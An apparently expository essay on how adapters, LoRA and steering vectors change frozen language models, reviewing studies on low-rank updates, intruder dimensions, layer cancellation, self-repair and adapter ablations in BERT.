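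Reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on MRPC is easier than it sounds. About two-thirds of the pairs do mean the same, so a model that always answers yes is right about 67% of the time. Hu and colleagues list 90.9% for full fine-tuning of the larger RoBERTa, which would put the 90% threshold at about 82%. Training 207 numbers then has to achieve only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering yes, and the remaining improvement could require training many more.

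Hu and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for LoRA. They hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix has a low rank, meaning that its output varies in only a few independent directions. GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 wide, yet rank-1 changes to the query and value matrices scored 73.4 on WikiSQL, where the model writes a database query to answer a question. Rank 64 scored 73.5 and full fine-tuning scored 73.8. Even rank 1 means training 4.7 million numbers across the 96 layers. Hu and colleagues didn't expect a low rank to suffice everywhere, for example on a task in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran over 3,000 experiments and found that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of its successors. They also note that it often falls short of full fine-tuning on complex tasks.

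Hu and colleagues also measured the size of the change. In one layer of GPT-3, the query matrix had a size of 61.95 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the rank-4 update had a size of 6.91. Along the few directions that the update uses, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32. So the update was about 11% of the matrix's size overall, but over 20 times its size in the directions where the update acted. They conclude that LoRA amplifies features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise. The ratio fell to about 2 at rank 64, so I wouldn't read much into its exact value, but it does show that a change with few parameters can be large in the directions where it acts.

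### When a weight change amounts to a constant vector

Changing a weight matrix has the same effect as adding something to its output:

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x = Wx + \delta(x)$$

Interpretability researchers call it steering when they add vectors to a model's activations directly, and Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering belongs with adapters and LoRA as a form of adaptation. The simplest kind adds the same vector for every input. To see when that can replace $\delta(x)$, let $\mu$ be the average of $x$ over the task's inputs and split the shift in two:

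$$\delta(x) = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(x-\mu)$$

The constant $\Delta W\mu$ approximates $\Delta Wx$ with the least mean squared error, leaving a remainder of $\Delta W(x-\mu)$. For a rank-1 update $\Delta W = ba^\top$, the shift is $(a \cdot x)\,b$, which always lies along $b$ but varies in size with the input. The mean squared error of the best constant is then $|b|^2\,\text{Var}(a \cdot x)$.

A constant therefore works well if $a \cdot x$ hardly varies, as it might when a task always calls for longer answers. It fails if the shift has to depend on the input. Suppose half of the film reviews are favourable, with $a \cdot x = +1$, and half are unfavourable, with $a \cdot x = -1$. The best constant is then zero, which is the same as adding no shift.

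This is only about approximating $\delta(x)$, and a constant vector can do more than the formula suggests if nonlinear layers follow it. For example, a frozen unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1 for every input, always outputs zero. Adding 0.5 to $s$ makes the unit active only for inputs whose original $s$ is above 0.5. The vector contains no information about the input, but it activates a frozen computation that distinguishes between inputs. After the last layer, no frozen computation is left to activate, so a constant vector can only raise or lower each word's score before the softmax by the same amount for every input.

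### Matching fine-tuning after every layer

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this comparison from one matrix to a whole layer. Most current language models use a feed-forward sublayer with a gate, $F(h) = W_d m$, where $m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For small changes to the three weight matrices, the output changes by approximately

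$$\Delta F \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\,\Delta m$$

A vector added to the sublayer's input can produce a change of the form $W_d\,\Delta m$, but not the term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. A vector added after the sublayer can produce both, but it can't respond directly to what attention and the skip connection contribute. In a Llama model that Adila and colleagues examined, the feed-forward output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output. They therefore intervene after the complete layer, where post-layer adapters sit.

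Some shift always reproduces a fine-tuned model at that point, because it can be defined as the difference between the two models' activations. Experiments therefore need to test whether a simple function can compute the shift. Adila and colleagues used $h \leftarrow h + W_2W_1h$ with rank 8 after every layer, which is a bottleneck adapter without the nonlinearity. They trained at most 0.04% of the parameters in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the average score on six benchmarks stayed within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. Adding a nonlinearity made little difference in models of 1.7 billion parameters or more.

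Some of this agreement means little. Winogrande offers two answers to each question, and the fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 51.4% on it, so matching that score only requires guessing. But the experiments also include a version with one constant vector per layer, which makes it possible to see where the shift has to depend on the input:

| Model and benchmark | Constant vector | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
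| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BoolQ | 74.2 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 39.7 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, ListOps (nested list operations) | 65.3 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 |

On BoolQ, a constant shift did as well as a rank-8 correction in the Llama model but lost 9 points in Gemma. Letting the size of the shift vary with the input recovered almost all of those points. On ListOps, varying the size along one direction didn't help, and Qwen needed several directions. So whether a constant shift is enough depends on the model as well as the task.

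Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is a first-order approximation, which may fail for large changes, and that the experiments don't separate the benefit of the position from the benefit of intervening at every layer. Their analysis shows that the two kinds of change aren't fully equivalent. Fine-tuning the last matrix of a feed-forward sublayer gives $x + (W+\Delta W)F(x)$, which leaves the stream $x$ unchanged. A linear correction after the layer acts on the sum $x + WF(x)$, so it can't in general change one term without changing the other.

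### Reasoning training with a handful of parameters

The smallest sufficient shifts come from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four models and trained only one constant vector per layer in this way. These are their scores after training and testing on GSM8K:

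| Model | Untrained | Constant vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The constant vectors can't contain anything about the numbers in a particular problem, so the frozen weights must do the arithmetic. This is stronger evidence for reuse than anything from BERT. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the pretrained model, but this assumes that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. Part of the gain probably also comes from formatting, because the reward requires the answer in a box, and a model that goes from 0.6% to 74% without any change to its weights could presumably already do some arithmetic. In three of the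 four models, the constant vectors stayed 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA recovered much of the difference, so some of the improvement seems to require a shift that depends on the input. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes a way to train the same kind of vectors without an answer key, using a reward based on the model's own solutions.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrix reads its input along a set of perpendicular directions (the columns of $V$), scales each by a singular value (in $\Sigma$), and writes the result along a matching set of directions (the columns of $U$). TinyLoRA keeps the two directions with the largest singular values and trains a short vector $v$ that remixes them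 through fixed random matrices $P_i$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Many weight matrices can share the same $v$. Training 13 numbers in total raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3 without training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning.

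The baseline is less certain than the final scores. The six-benchmark comparison takes its untrained scores from another group's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K rather than 76%. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points on GSM8K. Since the model's score differs by 12 points between the two evaluations, it is evidently sensitive to how questions are asked. This fits Morris and colleagues' guess that the model already has the knowledge and training changes only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All of their tests are in mathematics.

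Morris and colleagues' comparison with supervised training complicates the idea that adapters measure how close a model already is to a task. When the same model learned by imitating written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation forces a model to absorb the wording of each solution, while a reward only indicates whether the answer was right. The distance from model to task can't have changed between the two experiments, so the number of parameters an adapter needs depends partly on the training signal.

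Another experiment shows that a useful shift can be trivial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt, without modifying the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points. That was about three-quarters of the vector's gain, which works out to more than a third of the gain from full training.

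### Equal scores from different changes

If adapters and full fine-tuning both made the same small correction, they should change the weights in similar ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that they don't. They computed the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after training, then compared the ten output directions with the largest singular values in the trained matrix with all the output directions in the pretrained one. They called a direction an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction was below a chosen threshold.

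LoRA produced many intruders, and full fine-tuning almost none, even with thresholds as loose as 0.6 to 0.9. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but were absent at rank 2,048 in the version trained on mathematics. They also appeared in the smaller RoBERTa on six classification tasks where LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate.

The low rank itself helps explain this. If a change with a total size (Frobenius norm) of 8 goes into a single direction, that direction gets a singular value of 8. If the same change is spread evenly over 1,024 directions, each gets a singular value of only 0.25. Restricting the change to few parameters can therefore make it more disruptive to the matrix's structure.

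Intruders have little to do with performance on the new task but a lot to do with forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured in RoBERTa as the rise in loss on pretraining text. Across training runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.971. The correlation with test accuracy was −0.34 and not statistically significant. To check for a causal link, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix and left everything else in place:

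$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,u_i\sigma_i v_i^\top$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the intruder unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. In the Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. Shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit is specific to intruders.

LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after training on one task, at least with suitable settings. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA update into the weights, intruder dimensions accumulated and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than it did with full fine-tuning.

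These results rule out the simplest version of the small-shift view, in which an adapter finds roughly the change that full fine-tuning would have made. A weaker version is still consistent with them. Removing 70% of the strongest intruder dimension barely hurts performance on the task, so a smaller shift than the one LoRA found would have been enough, although nothing in particular leads training to find it.

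### What a small shift implies about separability

Even constant shifts can interact strongly, as in the toy model of the first section, where each adapter only added 2 to the stream.

The small-shift view gives a reason to expect separability when the shifts are short enough. In a smooth network, halving two shifts roughly halves the effect of each but divides their interaction by four. The combined effect of sufficiently short shifts is therefore close to the sum of their separate effects, whatever the network's internal structure. If the view is right, separately trained adapters should combine well when their shifts are short and worse as the shifts grow, which can be tested.

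The shifts that training produces often seem too large to fit this case. In the single-layer experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector added about 14 points, and vectors at many of the other 27 layers produced similar gains. Those gains can't simply add up, since the total would exceed 100%.

Additive adapters also would not show that the pretrained sublayers are separable. Suppose two frozen parts produce the numbers $u = 10$ and $v = 10$, and a later layer multiplies them to get 100. Raising either number by 0.1 adds 1 to the output, and raising both adds 2.01, so the interaction between the two shifts is only 0.01. But setting either number to zero reduces the output to zero, so by the measure from the first section, the interaction between the frozen parts is 100, the entire output.

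## The case that each adapter changes the work of the layers after it

Whatever an adapter adds to the residual stream becomes part of the input to every frozen sublayer after it. Adapters may work mainly because a small change in this input makes the frozen sublayers compute something different, and their new outputs provide most of what the task needs. Houlsby and colleagues suggest this when they compare adapters with ELMo, an earlier language model whose inner activations served as input features for other models. They note that using ELMo only reads from the inner layers, whereas adapters write to them, "re-configuring the processing of features through the entire network".

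Their passing remark fits badly with the idea that adapters leave the pretrained computation intact. If they are right, one adapter's effect could depend on everything else that writes to the residual stream.

### An exact sum of terms that depend on one another

In a GPT-style model, the stream after the last of $L$ layers is

$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l + m_l)$$

where $z_0$ is the original token vector, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers in layer $l$. This is the sum that Elhage and colleagues describe. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry it through to the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. The model divides the final stream by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$, rescales each coordinate with a learned diagonal matrix $G$, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_U$:

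$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z_L)}\Big(z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l + m_l)\Big)\,G\,W_U$$

If we fix $\sigma$ at its value from a particular run, every sublayer contributes its own term to every logit, and the terms add exactly.

The terms still depend on one another. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the output of a network with three residual blocks, each with a skip connection around it:

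$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))\big)$$

The output of $f_1$ appears once as its own term and three times inside the inputs to later blocks, so changing it can change every term to its right.

Suppose an adapter adds a short vector $\delta$ to the stream just below a frozen sublayer $F$. The sublayer's output becomes approximately $F(x) + J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at the input $x$. The skip connection carries $\delta$ itself past the sublayer, so the stream above $F$ has moved by $(I+J)\delta$. After a second frozen sublayer it has moved by

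$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\delta = \delta + J_1\delta + J_2\delta + J_2J_1\delta$$

The adapter produces only the first of these four terms, and the frozen sublayers produce the other three. With ten sublayers above the adapter, there are 1,024 terms, and the adapter still produces only one. In an attention sublayer, the Jacobian also links different positions, because a shift at one token changes the keys and values that later tokens use.

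None of this rules out separability. If the Jacobians were the same for every input, the network above the adapters would be linear, and the effects of two shifts would add exactly, however much the frozen sublayers contributed. Interactions arise because the Jacobian itself changes with the input. Take a stream that is a single number, $x = 0.8$, and a later sublayer $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, so that the output is $x + F(x)$. Each of two adapters adds 0.5:

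| Adapters switched on | Stream below $F$ | $F$ adds | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| One | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Two separable adapters would change the output by 1.6, so the interaction is 0.2. It arises because the first shift must cover 0.2 to reach the threshold at 1, while the second starts above it. The Jacobian at $x = 0.8$ is zero, so the linear estimate would have been 0.5 for one adapter and 1.0 for both. That estimate would have been exact if the two shifts together had been shorter than 0.2.

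Normalisation makes parts interact even when they write to different coordinates. Suppose the stream is $(4, 0)$ and a later sublayer reads only the first coordinate, after the vector is divided by its length. The sublayer receives 1. An adapter that writes 3 into the second coordinate increases the vector's length from 4 to 5, so the sublayer now receives 0.8. A second adapter that adds another 3 to the same coordinate lowers this to about 0.55, a slightly larger drop than the first.

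### Layers that undo what the layer below has written

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly layers respond to one another by comparing the vectors they add to the stream, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward output as one contribution. If each layer built on the work of the last, the cosine similarity between contributions should be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, contributions of adjacent layers instead averaged a similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. If two contributions have equal length, −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such negative similarity.

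The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Training produces the pattern, which in OLMo 7B was absent after 5% of pretraining, visible after 21%, and stronger from then on.

Opposed vectors could have a common cause lower in the network, so Patrawala and colleagues also intervened. They multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded how the next layer's contribution changed. Doubling the first contribution made the second oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition. The cosine similarity changed almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the first contribution, the next layer in some cases wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one.

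They then used the Jacobian to find which directions the next layer cancels. The Jacobian of a whole layer isn't symmetric, so they averaged it with its transpose and computed the eigenvalues of the result. If a shift $\delta$ lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the next layer adds $\lambda\delta$ along that direction, leaving $(1+\lambda)\delta$. It may also add something in other directions. Among the strongest directions in the lower layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the next layer cancels some of these directions and amplifies others by about half. In adjacent pairs without the correction pattern, the eigenvalues clustered around zero.

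These numbers make the phrase "re-configuring the processing" somewhat more concrete. An adapter output of a given size could vanish within one layer or grow by 50%, depending on its direction. If the next layer cancels a direction and does nothing else with it, a shift along that direction hardly affects the loss, so the adapter gets little gradient towards using it.

The response also depends on the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers had a similarity below −0.1 on line breaks, compared with 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have high counts, as did tokens late in a long text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they say they didn't test this.

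The feed-forward sublayer causes most of the cancellation within a layer. Its output tends to point against both the previous layer's feed-forward output and the attention output just below it, whereas attention outputs in different layers mostly point in similar directions. The feed-forward sublayer may therefore partly cancel a large vector from the attention sublayer before it.

These results show that later layers depend on earlier ones, which isn't the same as interaction. A nearly linear response favors separability, because the effects of linear responses add up. But the experiment only rescaled what a layer already writes, whereas an adapter can write in new directions, and two adapters can write in two new directions at once. The linearity also has limits, since the correction began to weaken once the lower contribution was more than twice its normal size.

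### Networks that survive deletion and reordering

If layers depend heavily on one another, deleting one from a trained network should ruin the work of every layer above it. This happens in older designs. Veit and colleagues removed single layers from a 15-layer VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, and each removal reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network of 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks, removing a block that shrinks the image had a modest effect, and removing any other block made no noticeable difference. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering.

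They explain this by treating the network as a collection of paths. An input can go through each block or skip it, which gives $2^{54}$ possible paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Since the network still performs well with the remaining half, they conclude that the paths don't strongly depend on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined.

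In the unravelled formula, the block $f_3$ applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything below it, so its output generally can't be divided among the paths that lead into it. The effects of deleting blocks also don't seem to be additive. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to about 20%, an average of 1.4 points per block, although deleting a single block mostly had no noticeable effect. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop in performance.

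Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient travels along paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To test whether longer paths were needed, they trained a new network using only 23 random blocks at a time, and its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. In the expansion of $(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\delta$ and its longer versions, this would mean that the terms with very many Jacobians matter little, which would limit how far a change can spread through long chains of altered layers. But a path of five blocks still passes through five nonlinear functions. These are also image networks, and the path lengths may differ in a language model.

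Transformers can also lose almost any single layer with little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this more fully on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a million tokens of text, they deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining. The models' top prediction stayed the same for 72% to 95% of tokens. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

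A retention of 72% means that changing one layer alters more than a quarter of the top predictions, so these models are robust only in the sense that they keep working. The comparison between swapping and deleting is more informative. Let $F$ and $G$ be two adjacent layers that receive the stream $x$. To first order, deleting $F$ takes away

$$F(x) + J_G F(x)$$

which is its own output plus the next layer's response to it. Swapping the layers keeps both outputs and changes the result only by

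$$J_F\,G(x) - J_G\,F(x)$$

Swapping should therefore do less harm than deleting when the layers' responses to each other are small compared with their outputs. It can also do little harm when both responses are large but similar, because they cancel. Lad and colleagues take their result as evidence that some of the operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, but they say this needs further experiments.

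The choice of models also matters, because some of the best evidence for independent layers comes from models whose layers may be unusually independent. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between adjacent layers in only two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they didn't study Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, made GPT-2 more redundant. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that it may have prevented the correction pattern.

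*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) addresses what a model's depth is for if removing a middle layer barely changes its output. Many layers may do little. Another possibility is that later layers adjust when one is missing, in which case the output would stay stable because of dependence between layers.

### One adapter for 32 layers

A newer result suggests that vectors keep much of their meaning from layer to layer. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained adapters that help a frozen model describe its own activations. Their adapter takes a vector $h$ from inside the model and computes $\alpha h + b$, where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ a vector. This new vector replaces that of one token in a prompt asking what the token means, and the model answers.

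The training examples came from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations down into many directions, each ideally representing one topic or pattern. Pepper and colleagues had text-labeled directions for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. To score a description, they had the model write short texts that matched it and checked whether those texts activated the original direction. The hit rate was 41.0% for the untrained method and 64.7% with a separate adapter for each layer. A single adapter trained on all the layers, without information about which layer a vector came from, reached 65.7%.

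If the layers used unrelated codes, one scale and one offset would be unlikely to work for all of them. A shared code would make it easier for parts to work independently, since a later layer could process a vector the same way regardless of its source. However, Pepper and colleagues suggest that the vector $b$ may instead act as an extra prompt that steers the model towards giving good descriptions whatever the layer. In a related experiment on directions from these autoencoders, adding $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the training objective. The shared adapter also trained on examples from all 32 layers, which may explain its small lead.

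Unlike the adapters in the earlier sections, these feed a vector into the bottom of the model and leave the connections between its sublayers unchanged. The result is therefore about what vectors mean, not how one sublayer responds to another. Layers can share a code and still depend on each other's outputs. A shared code may make it easier for a layer to correct the previous one, because a layer can cancel part of what the previous layer wrote only if both use the same directions.

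### How later layers compensate for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues found direct evidence that later layers adjust. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each sublayer, they measured a direct effect and a total effect on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output itself adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the sublayer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let all later layers recompute.

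For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a useful sublayer also deprives later ones of its output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less once the attention sublayer supporting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention sublayer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would thus lower the logit by only about 0.3.

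Dropout can't explain this, because the model's training didn't use it. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits that could produce a total effect of zero. In both, an early part writes $x = u$ and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later part:

| Circuit | $f$ in the intact model | $y$ intact | $f$ after setting $x$ to 0 | $y$ after setting $x$ to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
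| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

The early part has the same direct effect in both circuits, and its total effect is zero in both. Under erasure it contributes nothing to the final answer, whereas under self-repair it supplies the whole answer, and a backup would supply it if the early part were removed. Telling the two apart requires looking at what $f$ does in the intact model.

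Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablating a head, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

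Some of this repair involves no other sublayer at all. Let $S$ be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and $S'$ its value after the ablation. The change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

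Specific neurons in the feed-forward sublayers account for some of the rest. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head near the top of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, so there seems to be no fixed set of backups.

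Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, a theory that would make self-repair unsurprising. It holds that the stream carries an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Removing a layer leaves more error, so later layers correct more. The theory would also explain why networks still work after a layer is deleted, even though their layers respond to one another. But it doesn't seem to hold for every part of a network. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that heads which copy earlier patterns in a text don't seem to have backups. They also warn that ablation can put a model into states that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may be an accident of the intervention.

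None of these experiments involved trained adapters. But if frozen layers can restore an output after part of the computation is removed, they may also counteract a shift that an adapter adds, and training would then have to find a shift that they don't counteract.

### What one can credit to a single part

In the example with two adapters and a threshold, an adapter's measured effect depends on whether it is added alone or removed from the pair. With both adapters on, each has written 0.5 to the stream. Adding either one alone raises the output by 0.8, and removing either one from the pair lowers it by 1.0. All three numbers are correct, but the effects of adding sum to 1.6 and the effects of removing sum to 2.0, while the joint effect is 1.8. Averaging the two effects gives 0.9 per adapter, which sums to 1.8, but switching an adapter on or off never changes the output by 0.9.

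Counting what each part added to the stream is the only way of attributing the output that is exact and also sums to the total. The final output of 2.6 consists of 0.8 from the original stream, 0.5 from each of the two adapters and 0.8 from the frozen sublayer. In a full-sized transformer, the outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers sum to the final stream in the same way, and their direct effects sum to the logits if we fix the normalisation factor at its value from that run. BERT rescales the stream after every sublayer, so we have to fix all of those factors as well. These sums describe the output for one input and don't predict what would happen if a part changed.

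The Jacobian gives a good estimate for short shifts but a poor one for shifts that cross a threshold, as in the example. Ablation measures the effect of a particular replacement exactly, but it is only a rough guide to how much a sublayer matters in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda consider it good enough for identifying which heads are important, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and repair is usually incomplete.

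A small ablation effect doesn't show that a sublayer does little, because later sublayers may have made up for its absence. A large direct effect can overstate a sublayer's contribution if a later feed-forward sublayer routinely cancels part of it. Adding up ablation effects to divide a task between attention and the feed-forward sublayers assumes that the interactions are zero.

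## What happens when trained adapters are removed

If each trained adapter makes a separate contribution, removing one should lower performance by the same amount regardless of which others remain. Removing every adapter and restoring the old normalisation parameters gives back the pretrained model exactly, so in that sense the original computation is always recoverable. It is less clear what the frozen layers compute while the adapters are running.

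### Removing BERT's adapters layer by layer

Houlsby and colleagues trained adapters of size 64 in the smaller, 12-layer BERT on MNLI and CoLA. They then removed the adapters from each continuous span of layers in turn, from a single layer up to all 12, and measured validation accuracy without retraining. Removing one layer's adapters lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them lowered it to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, which is what a model scores by always giving the most common answer. On MNLI, removing the adapters from layers 0 to 4 made almost no difference.

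Removing all the adapters cut accuracy on MNLI from about 83.7% to 37%, a relative loss of 56%. The twelve single removals each caused a loss of at most 2%, which adds up to at most 24%, less than half the loss from removing them all. On CoLA, the score fell to 69%, a loss of at most 31%, so the single losses could account for most or all of the drop.

Single removals could do so little harm for several reasons. The adapters may be redundant, so that several make the same correction and any one of them is enough. Each may add a small amount, with the model failing only when too many are missing. Or later layers may compensate for a missing adapter, as McGrath and colleagues found for attention sublayers. For example, two adapters might each write 1 towards the right answer. In the redundant case, a later part of the model passes on at most 1, so removing one adapter changes nothing. In the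 compensating case, a later part adds 0.7 whenever an adapter is missing, so removing one lowers the total only from 2 to 1.7.

| Explanation | Both present | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small additive effects | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Compensation | 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The MNLI result is compatible with additive effects, because accuracy only records whether an answer is right. Suppose each of the 12 layers' adapters adds 1 to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, and the lead without any adapters is −7. With all the adapters, the lead is 5. Removing any four layers' adapters leaves the answer right, and removing any six makes it wrong. The effects on the lead are perfectly additive, but the accuracy looks like strong redundancy. Distinguishing additive effects from redundancy requires measuring the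 logits. Another way to recognise compensation is to check whether a later part of the network changes its output when the adapter is removed.

The adapters may also do less than the drop to 37% suggests. Houlsby and colleagues trained the classifier and the layer-normalisation parameters together with the adapters, and didn't retrain either after removing them. The classifier therefore receives vectors unlike any it was trained on, and it can fail even if those vectors still contain the answer. The missing control is to remove all the adapters and retrain only the classifier.

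Another experiment in the same paper partly fills this gap. Fine-tuning only the top layer of the same BERT, with the 11 lower layers unchanged from pretraining, reached 77.8% on MNLI. Most of what the task needs is therefore available from the unmodified lower layers, and a good part of the fall to 37% may come from a mismatch between the parts that remained after the adapters were removed.

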